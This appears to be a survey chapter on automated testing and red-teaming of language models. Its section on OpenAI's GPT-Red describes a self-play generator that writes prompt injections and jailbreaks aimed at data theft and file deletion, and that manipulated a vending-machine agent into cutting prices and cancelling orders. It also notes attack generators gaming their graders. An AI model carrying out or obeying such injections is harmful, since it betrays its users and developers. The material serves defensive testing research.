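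That isn't always what a tester wants. In most conversations where the booking assistant writes "your seat is confirmed", it did book a seat. The tester would need to include the empty database in the description of the behaviour, or the investigator would mostly return harmless conversations.

Li and colleagues first gave the target a million passages of web text, recorded its continuations, and trained the investigator to guess each passage from its continuation. They then trained the investigator with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs. The investigator wrote several prompts for the same string, the program checked which of two prompts made the string more probable, and training shifted the investigator towards the better one.

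DPO often caused mode collapse. Some investigators learned to write mainly prompts of the form "repeat after me", followed by the string itself. Such prompts are fluent, and they earn a high reward because language models are good at repeating text. But a developer learns almost nothing from them except that the target can copy. DPO also requires the entropy and fluency weights to be equal (*β*₁ = *β*₂), so the researchers could not raise the reward for entropy without also raising the fluency penalty.

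Their remedy adapts the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 for optimising a function through a series of simpler problems. Each round trains a new investigator with the reward

log *q*(*y* | *x*) − *λ* log *p*ₒₗ𝒹(*x* | *y*), where *λ* = *β*₁ − *β*₂

Here *p*ₒₗ𝒹 is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds, and the program adds the new investigator to it after each round. A prompt that the earlier investigators would often have written carries a penalty. Suppose that *λ* = 0.5, one of the settings used, and that the earlier investigators write one prompt with probability 1 in 10 and another with probability 1 in a million. The rarer prompt gains 0.5 × log 100,000 ≈ 5.8 over the other, so it could be about 300 times less likely to produce the string and still get the same reward.

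Li and colleagues tested this on 4,096 strings that the target, Llama 3.1 8B, had produced from web text. A log-probability closer to zero means more success.

| Investigator | Average log-probability | Best of several attempts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
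| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Average of all four | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO made the typical prompt more successful but cut entropy by more than half. The next round produced a different strategy, opening with a table of facts, and a later one produced text that the string would naturally continue. The combined investigator does worse than DPO alone on its typical attempt but better on its best attempt. Variety helps here because the tester can try several prompts and keep the one that works.

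The benefit is harder to see on other tasks. For 50 harmful requests, with 25 attempts at each, DPO alone and the combined investigator both succeeded 98% of the time, although entropy rose from 0.30 to 2.08. Li and colleagues also extended the method to behaviours described in words, such as endorsing a common misconception. One model finds a response that fits the description, then another finds a prompt that produces that response. On 3,600 misconceptions, the success rate was 83.7% with DPO and 85.2% with the combined investigator. Pooling the attempts from three rounds raised it to 93%, but with 75 attempts per misconception instead of 25.

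Entropy can rise without any change of tactic. Li and colleagues also tested the investigators on 574 harmful strings. Entropy increased from 0.11 in the first round to 1.70 in the fourth, and the combined investigator reached 3.42. The four successful prompts they print, one from each round, all contain the string and instruct the target to reproduce it, in increasingly odd language. The penalty applied to particular prompts, so the investigator could avoid it by rewording the same instruction.

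### Narrowing against a target that adapts

The targets discussed so far stayed the same while the generator trained. In practice, developers fix the faults that testing reveals, which might force the generator to find new ones. Two November 2026 studies by Chris Tava of Microsoft examine how such fixes affect the generator.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to attack Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The generator wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours and was rewarded only for attacks that succeeded. Each of three runs included 24 generator updates, and after every two, Tava trained the target to refuse successful attacks.

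To measure diversity, Tava had each version of the generator write eight attacks for each of 26 other behaviours, then averaged the embedding distance between attacks for the same behaviour. At the end of the three runs, this average was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 times the untrained generator's. The share of behaviours for which the first attack succeeded against the original target rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%.

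Diversity rose at first in two of the runs, reaching 1.66 times its starting level in one, so a tester who checked early would have seen no problem. The attacks also grew longer, which may explain part of the later decline, because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length gave 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava decided to stop after seeing interim results, so the statistical margins are somewhat optimistic.

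The follow-up, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared three settings, with one run of each.

| Setting | Diversity retained after 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Target adapts | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Target stays fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Target adapts, generator learns at half speed | 1.00 | 0.71 |

An adapting target seems to have delayed the narrowing but not prevented it. The timing is uncertain because each setting was run only once, and two runs with identical settings for the first two updates already differed by 0.16. The gap after 12 updates was more than twice that, but it had almost disappeared by the end.

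Tava traces the narrowing to the reward. In all 72 generator updates of the original three runs, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than the full set of attacks was. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than others. A generator that learns only from success would therefore move towards these similar attacks, whether or not the target changes. This fits the earlier argument that mode collapse is built into the objective, but Tava didn't test whether changing the reward would stop the narrowing.

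### Choosing what counts as different

Tava's follow-up also measured diversity of wording, based on the three-word sequences that two attacks share. By this measure, diversity stayed between 98% and 104% of its starting level in every run, while the embedding measure fell by up to half. Yet by the end of the run with an adapting target, more than 80% of the training attacks began with the same four words. Attacks for one behaviour shared very few three-word sequences at the start, so the wording measure began near its maximum and one shared opening hardly changed it.

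A tester who had chosen the wording measure would have reported that the generator kept its variety. Both measures record real kinds of difference, but someone has to decide which differences matter, and the generator will then produce those. The same is true of a list of categories. If the grid for the booking assistant has no row for customers who ask about an earlier booking, the tests can fill every cell without including any such customer.

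Researchers working on image recognition once hoped to avoid this choice by taking the categories from the system itself. A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, that each produce a number in response to an input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*. A test covers a neuron if it pushes that neuron's output above a threshold, and the coverage of a test set is the share of neurons that at least one test covers. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers measure the share of a program's statements that their tests execute. That measure is of little use for a neural network because almost any input runs the same lines of code, whereas neuron coverage varies with the input. All 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits together covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to leave many neurons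 for a generator to try to cover.

Neuron coverage turned out to be a poor guide to faults. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of a network's neurons, and reports finding further misbehaviour after coverage was complete. How fast coverage rises depends on the network and on the threshold, which again someone has to choose. In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues doubted that raising coverage was a meaningful goal for a test generator, according to *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022).

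The analogy with software probably fails because uncovered code is a definite gap in testing, while an uncovered neuron may not be. If no test executes a statement, no test can reveal a fault in it. A neuron, however, contributes to many different decisions, and pushing it past a threshold once does not show that the network handles any of them correctly. Before relying on a measure of variety, a tester can plant known faults in a copy of the booking assistant and check whether test sets that score higher find more of them.

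## Rewarding difficulty without asking the impossible

A varied set of tests can still be too easy. If the target passes nearly all of them, developers learn little about what to fix, and two models of quite different ability may get the same score. Rewarding the generator when the target scores low encourages harder tests, but it rewards impossible tests most, because the target always fails them. For example, developers would learn nothing from a generated test that requires the booking assistant to book a seat on a sold-out flight.

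Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied this problem with a program that designed mazes for a learning agent by choosing where to put the agent, the goal and the walls. Under a criterion called minimax, which rewards the generator when the agent scores low, the generator walled off the goal. Placing everything at random avoided this but seldom produced anything like a maze.

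### Regret

Their alternative was to reward *regret*, an idea from decision theory. The regret of a test is the best achievable score minus the target's score. Suppose that the tester scores three booking tests from 0 to 1:

| Test | Best achievable score | Target's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: get a seat on a sold-out flight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy: book a free seat without complications | 1 | 1 | 0 |
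| Hard but passable: handle a timeout just after the customer changes the passenger's name | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose the target scores 0 on an impossible test and 0.2 on a hard test that can be passed. A generator that minimises the target's score will choose the impossible test, whereas one that maximises regret will choose the hard one.

The tester can measure the target's score by running the test, but usually nobody knows the best achievable score. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. The generator builds mazes, both agents attempt each one several times, and the program subtracts the target's average score from the second agent's best score. The generator and the second agent both receive this difference as their reward, while the target learns to reduce it. A maze with no way through earns them nothing, because both agents score zero. If the agents also get a bonus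 for speed, the most rewarding maze is the easiest one that the second agent can solve and the target cannot, so the generator must find harder mazes as the target improves.

The mazes became more complex during training, and the agents trained on them did better on human-designed mazes. On one labyrinth they succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained under minimax and none for agents trained on random mazes. In another experiment, the generator pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers removed the limit on how hard it could push, the minimax generator drove the robot's score to zero and kept it there, while the regret generator kept the task feasible. These experiments measured how well agents learned, so they are only indirect evidence that regret produces good tests.

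The estimate of the best score can be too low or too high. If the second agent also fails a passable test, the estimated regret is zero and the generator is not rewarded for writing similar tests. This is a serious limitation when the target is already the most capable system available. Luck can make the estimate too high. Nobody can guess a coin toss correctly more than half the time on average, so a target that scores 0.5 has a true regret of zero. But the second agent's best result from several guesses will almost always be 1, which makes the estimated regret close to 0.5.

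For some rules, the best achievable score is known and doesn't need to be estimated. The booking assistant can always avoid a false confirmation by saying nothing about bookings, so the best achievable score on that rule is 1 in every test, and regret equals the target's failure rate. Impossible tests become a problem again if the specification also requires the assistant to make bookings.

### Other ways to show that a test is passable

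If the target model sometimes passes a test, that can show the test is possible to pass. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) describes three earlier systems, Absolute Zero, R-Zero and STP, that reward a generator for problems that a model solves only some of the time. These systems write problems for training, but a tester could use the same criterion. The criterion depends on knowing when the model is right. STP has a formal verifier check every proof, whereas R-Zero treats the model's most common answer as correct, which becomes less reliable as questions get harder. The criterion also discards every problem that the model always fails. Many of those may be impossible, but others may be the difficult, solvable problems that a tester wants.

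Another drawback is that a problem's difficulty changes as the model learns. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* avoids this by having its generator write optimisation problems for a conventional solving program and rewarding it for the effort the program needs to solve them. This gives difficulty a fixed scale, though it works only where such a program exists. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) considers the compute needed to evaluate tasks. Checking that a task is valid takes little compute. For a planted software bug, for example, the check is that a previously passing test now fails. It takes much more compute to find out whether a model solves the task only sometimes, because the model must attempt it repeatedly.

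A tester can also require the generator to supply a solution. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) based their method on the public duels of 16th-century mathematicians. One model writes a puzzle and provides its own answer. The puzzle is a short program that returns "true" for a correct answer. The model scores a point only if its answer works and its opponent fails to find one that does. If the model's own answer is wrong, the opponent gets the point.

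In 918 duels among 18 models, the models were much worse at writing hard but solvable puzzles than at solving puzzles. The puzzle-writer's own answer was wrong 28.2% of the time, and the opponent solved the puzzle 55.6% of the time, so only about one puzzle in six was both valid and too hard for the opponent. GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of the valid puzzles it received but won only 38.2% of the rounds in which it wrote the puzzle.

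Knowing the answer to a puzzle does not prove that anyone else could work it out. For example, a model could choose a secret number, scramble it with a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and ask for the number. The strongest puzzle-writers did favour cryptographic puzzles. However, Henniger and Poesia report that either the opponent or the writer, working without its notes, found an answer to 95% of valid puzzles, so such unfair puzzles cannot have been common. *ZeroSumEval* (2025) includes a similar check. A program picks an answer and a model writes a question to fit it. The model must then answer its own question without seeing the chosen answer.

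### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

A benchmark's developers can start from a large pool of questions and keep those that a chosen model gets wrong, instead of writing hard questions themselves. This method, called *adversarial filtering*, has the same weakness as any criterion that rewards low scores. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, a good model will be marked wrong, and the filter will keep the question.

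*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argued that collecting failures of current models is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Keeping only the questions that one model gets wrong removes questions that test skills it already has, so the benchmark may no longer cover those skills. It can also reward a new model for being different without being better. Suppose that models A and B each miss 100 questions in a pool of 1,000, with no overlap. If the benchmark consists of the 100 questions A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, although they are equally accurate on the pool.

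*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured these effects with a filtering algorithm called AFLite. The algorithm trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data, using a model's internal representation of each question as input. It removes the questions that more than a set share of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process. The researchers ran AFLite with representations from each of 18 models in turn.

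Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. On a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the ranking of the models depended on which one was used as the filter. A model typically fell several places when it was the filter, and never rose. Some of these changes in rank may be noise, since a few questions can reorder models that all score close to chance.

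Stronger filters also kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The comparison between models therefore relied on the questions whose correct answers were least certain.

These models were small by current standards, but newer benchmarks still filter questions, often with a panel of models. Justin Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model's score on the remaining questions can never be higher when it votes on the panel than when an outside model takes its place, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Suppose a panel of four models keeps a question if fewer than two solve it. When exactly one of the other three has solved a question, model A's vote decides, and the question stays only if A failed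 it.

For example, suppose 100 questions stay in the benchmark however the fourth model votes, and A solves 20 of them. The fourth vote decides whether another 100 stay, and A solves 50 of those. If A is the fourth model, the benchmark keeps the 50 that A failed, and A scores 20 out of 150, or 13%. If an outside model replaces A and also solves half of the second 100, independently of A, the benchmark again keeps 50, but A solves about 25 of them. A then scores about 45 out of 150, or 30%.

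Li found some wider effects on real benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty extended to answers that panel members gave in a different prompt format. When half of a panel came from one line of models, that line's other models were also at a small disadvantage. On MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, the unexplained changes in ranking mainly affected models that scored close to chance and descendants of Llama 2, whose line supplied half of the panel's votes. Li could not establish any ranking reversal among the panel's own models and unrelated systems, which suggests that filtering distorted this benchmark less than one might fear from Phang and colleagues' experiments.

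### AutoBencher's four criteria

Difficulty is only one of the things benchmark developers want. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) states four criteria and uses a program to search for questions that satisfy them. The generator, GPT-4, proposes topics and writes a set of questions on each, and the program scores each set by how a group of models performs on it.

- *Salience* is 1 if the topic matters and 0 if it does not. For factual questions, a topic counts as salient if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.
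- *Difficulty* is the error rate of the best model, or 1 minus the highest accuracy.
- *Separability* is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy of the group.
- *Novelty* is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' accuracies and the accuracies that earlier benchmarks would predict. A set is novel if it ranks the models in an unexpected order, even if its questions look like old ones.

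Among salient topics, the program looks for the highest value of

*J* = novelty + *β*₁ × difficulty + *β*₂ × separability

with *β*₁ = 1 and *β*₂ = 10. Separability helps to keep out impossible questions, much as regret does. Suppose that three models answer each of three question sets, and leave novelty aside:

| Question set | Accuracy of the three models | Difficulty | Separability | Difficulty + 10 × separability |
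|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but passable | 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The combined score selects the hard but passable set instead of the impossible one that difficulty alone would select. However, AutoBencher applies the full formula only at the end, when it chooses among the topics it has found. During the search, it looks for topics on which a single model does badly, because the other measures require running every model on every topic.

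The search could therefore favour questions with wrong answers. To prevent this, the program gives GPT-4 resources that the tested models do not get. GPT-4 receives a set of Wikipedia articles for factual questions and software that computes the answer for mathematical ones. These resources also let GPT-4 write questions that it could not reliably answer alone.

Models made 22% more errors on the resulting questions than on existing benchmarks, and their rankings were less predictable. Gemini Pro, which ranked sixth on average on existing economics questions, came sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. The mathematics questions, however, separated the models less well than human-written ones did. Paid annotators found errors in about 5% of the questions, from 3% in mathematics and economics to about 7% in history and science. Li, Kaiyom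 and colleagues point out that human-written datasets have similar error rates, of 1% to 5%.

Wrong reference answers matter more in a hard benchmark because they can make up a large share of the apparent failures. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) is a set of automatically generated programming problems. Six annotators checked some of them and judged 87.6% valid. Claude Opus 4 scored 44.6% in the same programming languages. If it failed every invalid problem, those problems would account for about 22% of its failures. Expert-written questions have this problem too. *HLE-Verified* (2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that experts wrote to be hard for leading models. Among the items that did not pass the first check, the recorded answers, and especially the explanations, were invalid or uncertain much more often than the questions.

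Recent work supports giving separability a large weight. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), several models designed test sets and a panel of models answered them. Invalid questions tended to separate the panel poorly (a correlation of −0.62). Models' skill at answering questions correlated only moderately with their skill at designing them (0.37). *SSP-Bench* (2026) selects questions about safety, security and privacy by difficulty, separability, diversity and novelty, and gives separability the most weight. It defines difficulty as the share of models that fail and measures novelty by distance in meaning from existing questions.

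Separability cannot establish that a question is valid. An ambiguous question will separate two models if one happens to guess what its writer meant. Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) warn that tests which run correctly also still need checking for validity. In *BenchMeUp*, they used language-model agents to build software-engineering tests from written descriptions. When they checked all 198 tests against their sources, the descriptions and the expected results, 180 met every criterion, compared with 10 of the 200 that a general-purpose coding agent had produced.

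### GPT-Red

In *self-play*, the generator and the target train against each other, so the tests become harder as the target improves, whereas a benchmark's questions stay fixed after publication. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used self-play to train a generator with about as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

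GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model in the chat. An indirect injection is in something that the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. Training starts from GPT-5.5 and repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a target from a pool of models.
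2. It picks a place for the attack, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the target send (simulated) private data to an outsider.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the target, studies the results and submits one final attack. The trial runs do not count.
4. The program checks that the final attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts a valid attack, and the target continues with its task.
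6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The target earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The target must also complete the task to earn its full reward, so refusing to do anything is not enough. For the test to be fair, the task must still be possible after the attack. Most of the tasks are ones OpenAI already uses to train its models, and GPT-Red may change only part of what the target reads. If it replaces an image, for example, the new one must keep the facts the target needs to answer the user. OpenAI relies on rules like these, whereas Dennis and colleagues used a second agent to show that a test was passable.

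GPT-Red may edit a single tool response or a few ordinary files, but not protected files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require a certain format. Ordinary programs and language models together check that GPT-Red follows these rules. Wallace and colleagues judge the checks highly effective based on a qualitative assessment, but give no error rate.

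Two filters apply to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden content from a model. The reward for a jailbreak depends on how close the model's response comes to the most harmful possible answer. A generator could easily earn a high reward by including the harmful content in its own message and asking the model to translate it, so one filter rejects such attacks. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

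Even so, some attacks exploited the scoring rules. In one example, the target's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attack was a request for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A person might well say the target had done nothing wrong, and it could hardly have satisfied both the user and the grader. Wallace and colleagues call such ambiguous cases common tricks of their attack models. Another attack was a request for a structure with so many nested levels that the target was likely to make a formatting mistake. Such a mistake is a real error, but it reflects the target's limited ability more than a vulnerability to manipulation.

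In early experiments with only one target, the generator often suffered mode collapse. Training it against many targets, each robust to different attacks, encouraged it to look for each target's weaknesses. After one run against nine fixed targets, attacks written for one target often failed against others, which suggests that the generator had learned more than a single attack that works on every target. The researchers also read samples and found them diverse, but report no score for variety.

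To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had attacked AI agents. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the system succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that this does not make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it did not consider. The result is also not due to training alone, because GPT-5.5, without special training, roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack and did much better once it could practise on the target.

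GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals. It cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and tested the result in several ways:

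| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeed |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeed |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | The model resists between just over 50% and 89% |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeed, after correction of one grading error |

Of these figures, the 0.05% is the weakest evidence of how GPT-5.6 would handle other attackers, because the model had trained on attacks from the same generator. Its success against the human attacks is more independent evidence, but people wrote those attacks for earlier models and could not adapt them to this one. The tests on material kept out of training are deliberately hard. In one, the model trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and was then tested on the stronger half. OpenAI reports that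 GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did not refuse more legitimate requests, so the improvement does not seem to come from the model doing less.

### What self-play leaves fixed

OpenAI expects each more robust model to help train a stronger generator, which will then help make the next model more robust. But people still decide what counts as progress by specifying, for every kind of task, GPT-Red's goals, where it may write and the rules for a valid attack.

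The goals include stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files. If nobody lists a goal such as slanting a summary in favour of one company, the generator gets no reward for achieving it, however vulnerable the target is. The places the generator is allowed to edit also limit the search. Because GPT-Red can usually edit only one tool response, it cannot find an attack that splits its instructions between an email and a calendar entry, though a real attacker could perhaps send both.

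The validity rules are harder to set. If they are too loose, the generator will collect false alarms like the one about Chinese characters, but if they are too strict, they will discard real attacks. The filter against implausible conversations removes a good deal of nonsense, but it can also discard attacks that work, because a real attacker can send nonsense too.

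## Searching for disagreement when no right answer is known

The rewards for failure and for difficulty both depend on a judge that can tell a good response from a bad one. Where no such judge exists (the oracle problem), a tester can still compare responses with each other. If two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which.

### Comparing systems and comparing wordings

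*Differential testing* is a search for inputs on which two or more systems disagree. For two systems *f* and *g*, the criterion is

*J*(*x*) = 1 if *c*(*f*(*x*)) ≠ *c*(*g*(*x*)), and 0 otherwise

The function *c* keeps only the part of a response that the tester wants to compare. Language models seldom phrase a reply the same way twice, so without *c* almost every input would count as a disagreement. For the booking assistant, *c* could record whether the reply confirms a seat. Suppose the tester runs an old and a new version of the assistant against the same simulated timeout. If the old version reports a problem and the new one confirms the seat, the generator receives a reward, even though nobody has specified which reply is right.

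The systems a tester compares determine what a disagreement can reveal. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares copies of one model that run at different levels of numerical precision, so precision is the only possible cause of a difference. *BACE* (2026) compares candidate programs that have behaved identically on every test so far. A language model writes a script that produces new inputs. When two programs give different outputs for the same input, BACE creates two test cases, one for each output. At least one of the two must be wrong, so the method still needs other evidence to choose between them.

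*Metamorphic testing*, which dates from 1998, needs only one system. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, often no effect at all. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a rule of the form

*P*(*x*, *x*′) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′))

Here *P* relates the original input *x* to the changed input *x*′, and *Q* relates the two outputs. The criterion *J* is 1 when *P* holds and *Q* does not. For a program that squares numbers, *x*′ = −*x* should give the same output as *x*, whatever that output is.

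For the booking assistant, *P* could be that *x*′ asks for the same seat in different words, and *Q* that both replies agree on whether the customer has the seat. An assistant that always writes "You're all set" would pass this test. It would fail a second test, where *P* is that the reservation system times out in *x* but works in *x*′, with the conversation otherwise the same, and *Q* is that the two replies differ.

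Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier research and used 36 of them to test three language models from 2023 and 2024, running about 560,000 tests. The tasks included answering questions about a passage and rating how positive a text was. On average, the models' outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests. The researchers read 967 of these violations and judged 62% to be real faults. They sampled equally from every relation, task and model, so the share among all violations may differ. In many of the false alarms, the program had changed the input too much. For example, one misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question unreadable.

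Because the inputs came from datasets with known answers, Cho and colleagues could also count the errors the method missed. The model's answer to the original input was wrong in about 37% of tests, and in almost three quarters of those the relation still held. A model that misunderstands a passage often misunderstands a reworded version in the same way. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, which usually points to a fault that checking the original answer against the dataset's label would not have found.

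A violation is also hard to fix. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, notes that a failed test of ordinary software points engineers to a particular place in the code, but the cause of a language model's inconsistency may lie in billions of parameters.

### Checking answers that people cannot verify

The same idea can expose mistakes in systems that outperform every available judge. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for rules that the right answers must obey, even when nobody knows what those answers are. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it breaks this rule, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

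Fluri and colleagues' clearest case was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board cannot change who is winning. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.01% of randomly generated positions, a rotation or reflection changed the evaluation by more than 0.75. The researchers then searched for more such positions by repeatedly altering the ones with the largest discrepancies. Over three runs, the search found differences above 0.75 in 0.08% to 0.2% of positions, but it found fewer small differences than random sampling did.

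Researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. They also had GPT-4 make forecasts and counted strong violations of several rules of probability. In addition, they tried instructing GPT-4 to work out what the opposite question was and answer both together.

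| Rule | Strong violations by GPT-4 | With the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction helped only with the rule it was written for. The increases in the lower rows are small given samples of 104 and 51 questions, so they are weak evidence of harm. But a developer who trains a model to pass one consistency check cannot assume that the model's forecasts have become more coherent in general.

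*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) makes these checks easier to compare by measuring every violation as the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In a simple version, a forecaster who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents.

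*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) adapts its checks from economists' surveys of what people would pay for things that no market sells. It warns that "consistency is not accuracy". A model could pass the checks without weighing the question by applying a rule of thumb, such as offering a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance. A similar shortcut may explain why GPT-3.5 was more consistent about bail than about forecasts. Each suspect's record had only a few features, and a simple rule applied to a few features will seldom produce inconsistent answers, even if the rule is unjust.

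### A stress test for a written specification

Disagreement can also expose faults in the written specifications that AI companies train models to follow. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used language models to write requests that bring two principles in a specification into conflict.

The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "social equity" and "business effectiveness". They drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, three models wrote a request that made it hard to satisfy both values. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. The models then wrote two more versions of each request, in which the user already leaned towards one value or the other.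 After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, which they narrowed to about 300,000 that were reasonably distinct.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible ways of answering, from strong opposition to a value (0) to strong support (6), and then matched every answer to one of them. The disagreement score is

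*D*(*x*) = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. The researchers counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. If six models score 5 on social equity and six score 1, the standard deviation is 2 and the request qualifies. If eleven models score 2 and one scores 6, it is only about 1.1. This measure therefore favours requests that split the models into camps, and Zhang and colleagues used a separate count to find answers that stood far from nearly all the others. One of those came from Grok 4, which told an undecided voter whom to vote for.

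More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. To interpret this disagreement, the researchers used OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification then public. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column below describes 1,000 requests.

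| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The result in the middle row is partly expected, since five different answers give the judges more chances to object than five similar ones. The bottom row is better evidence of a fault in the specification. When models try very different answers and none is acceptable, the specification may not allow an acceptable answer. A person who selected requests by disagreement among the OpenAI models would find about 51 such requests in 1,000, compared with 11 by selecting at random. The share of such requests rose from 0.7% in the lowest range of disagreement to 9.7% in the highest.

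Some of these requests exposed contradictions. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous information, so when a request has both innocent and harmful uses, every answer can break one principle or the other. Others exposed vague wording. One answer to the question about internet prices stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges decided that neither was "objective".

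The number of faults the method finds depends heavily on the judges. Their agreement was moderate (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% would have been 49.4%. One disputed answer was a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories was itself inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues caution that the values came from conversations with Claude, that Claude models did most of the scoring, and that differences in training may explain some of the disagreement.

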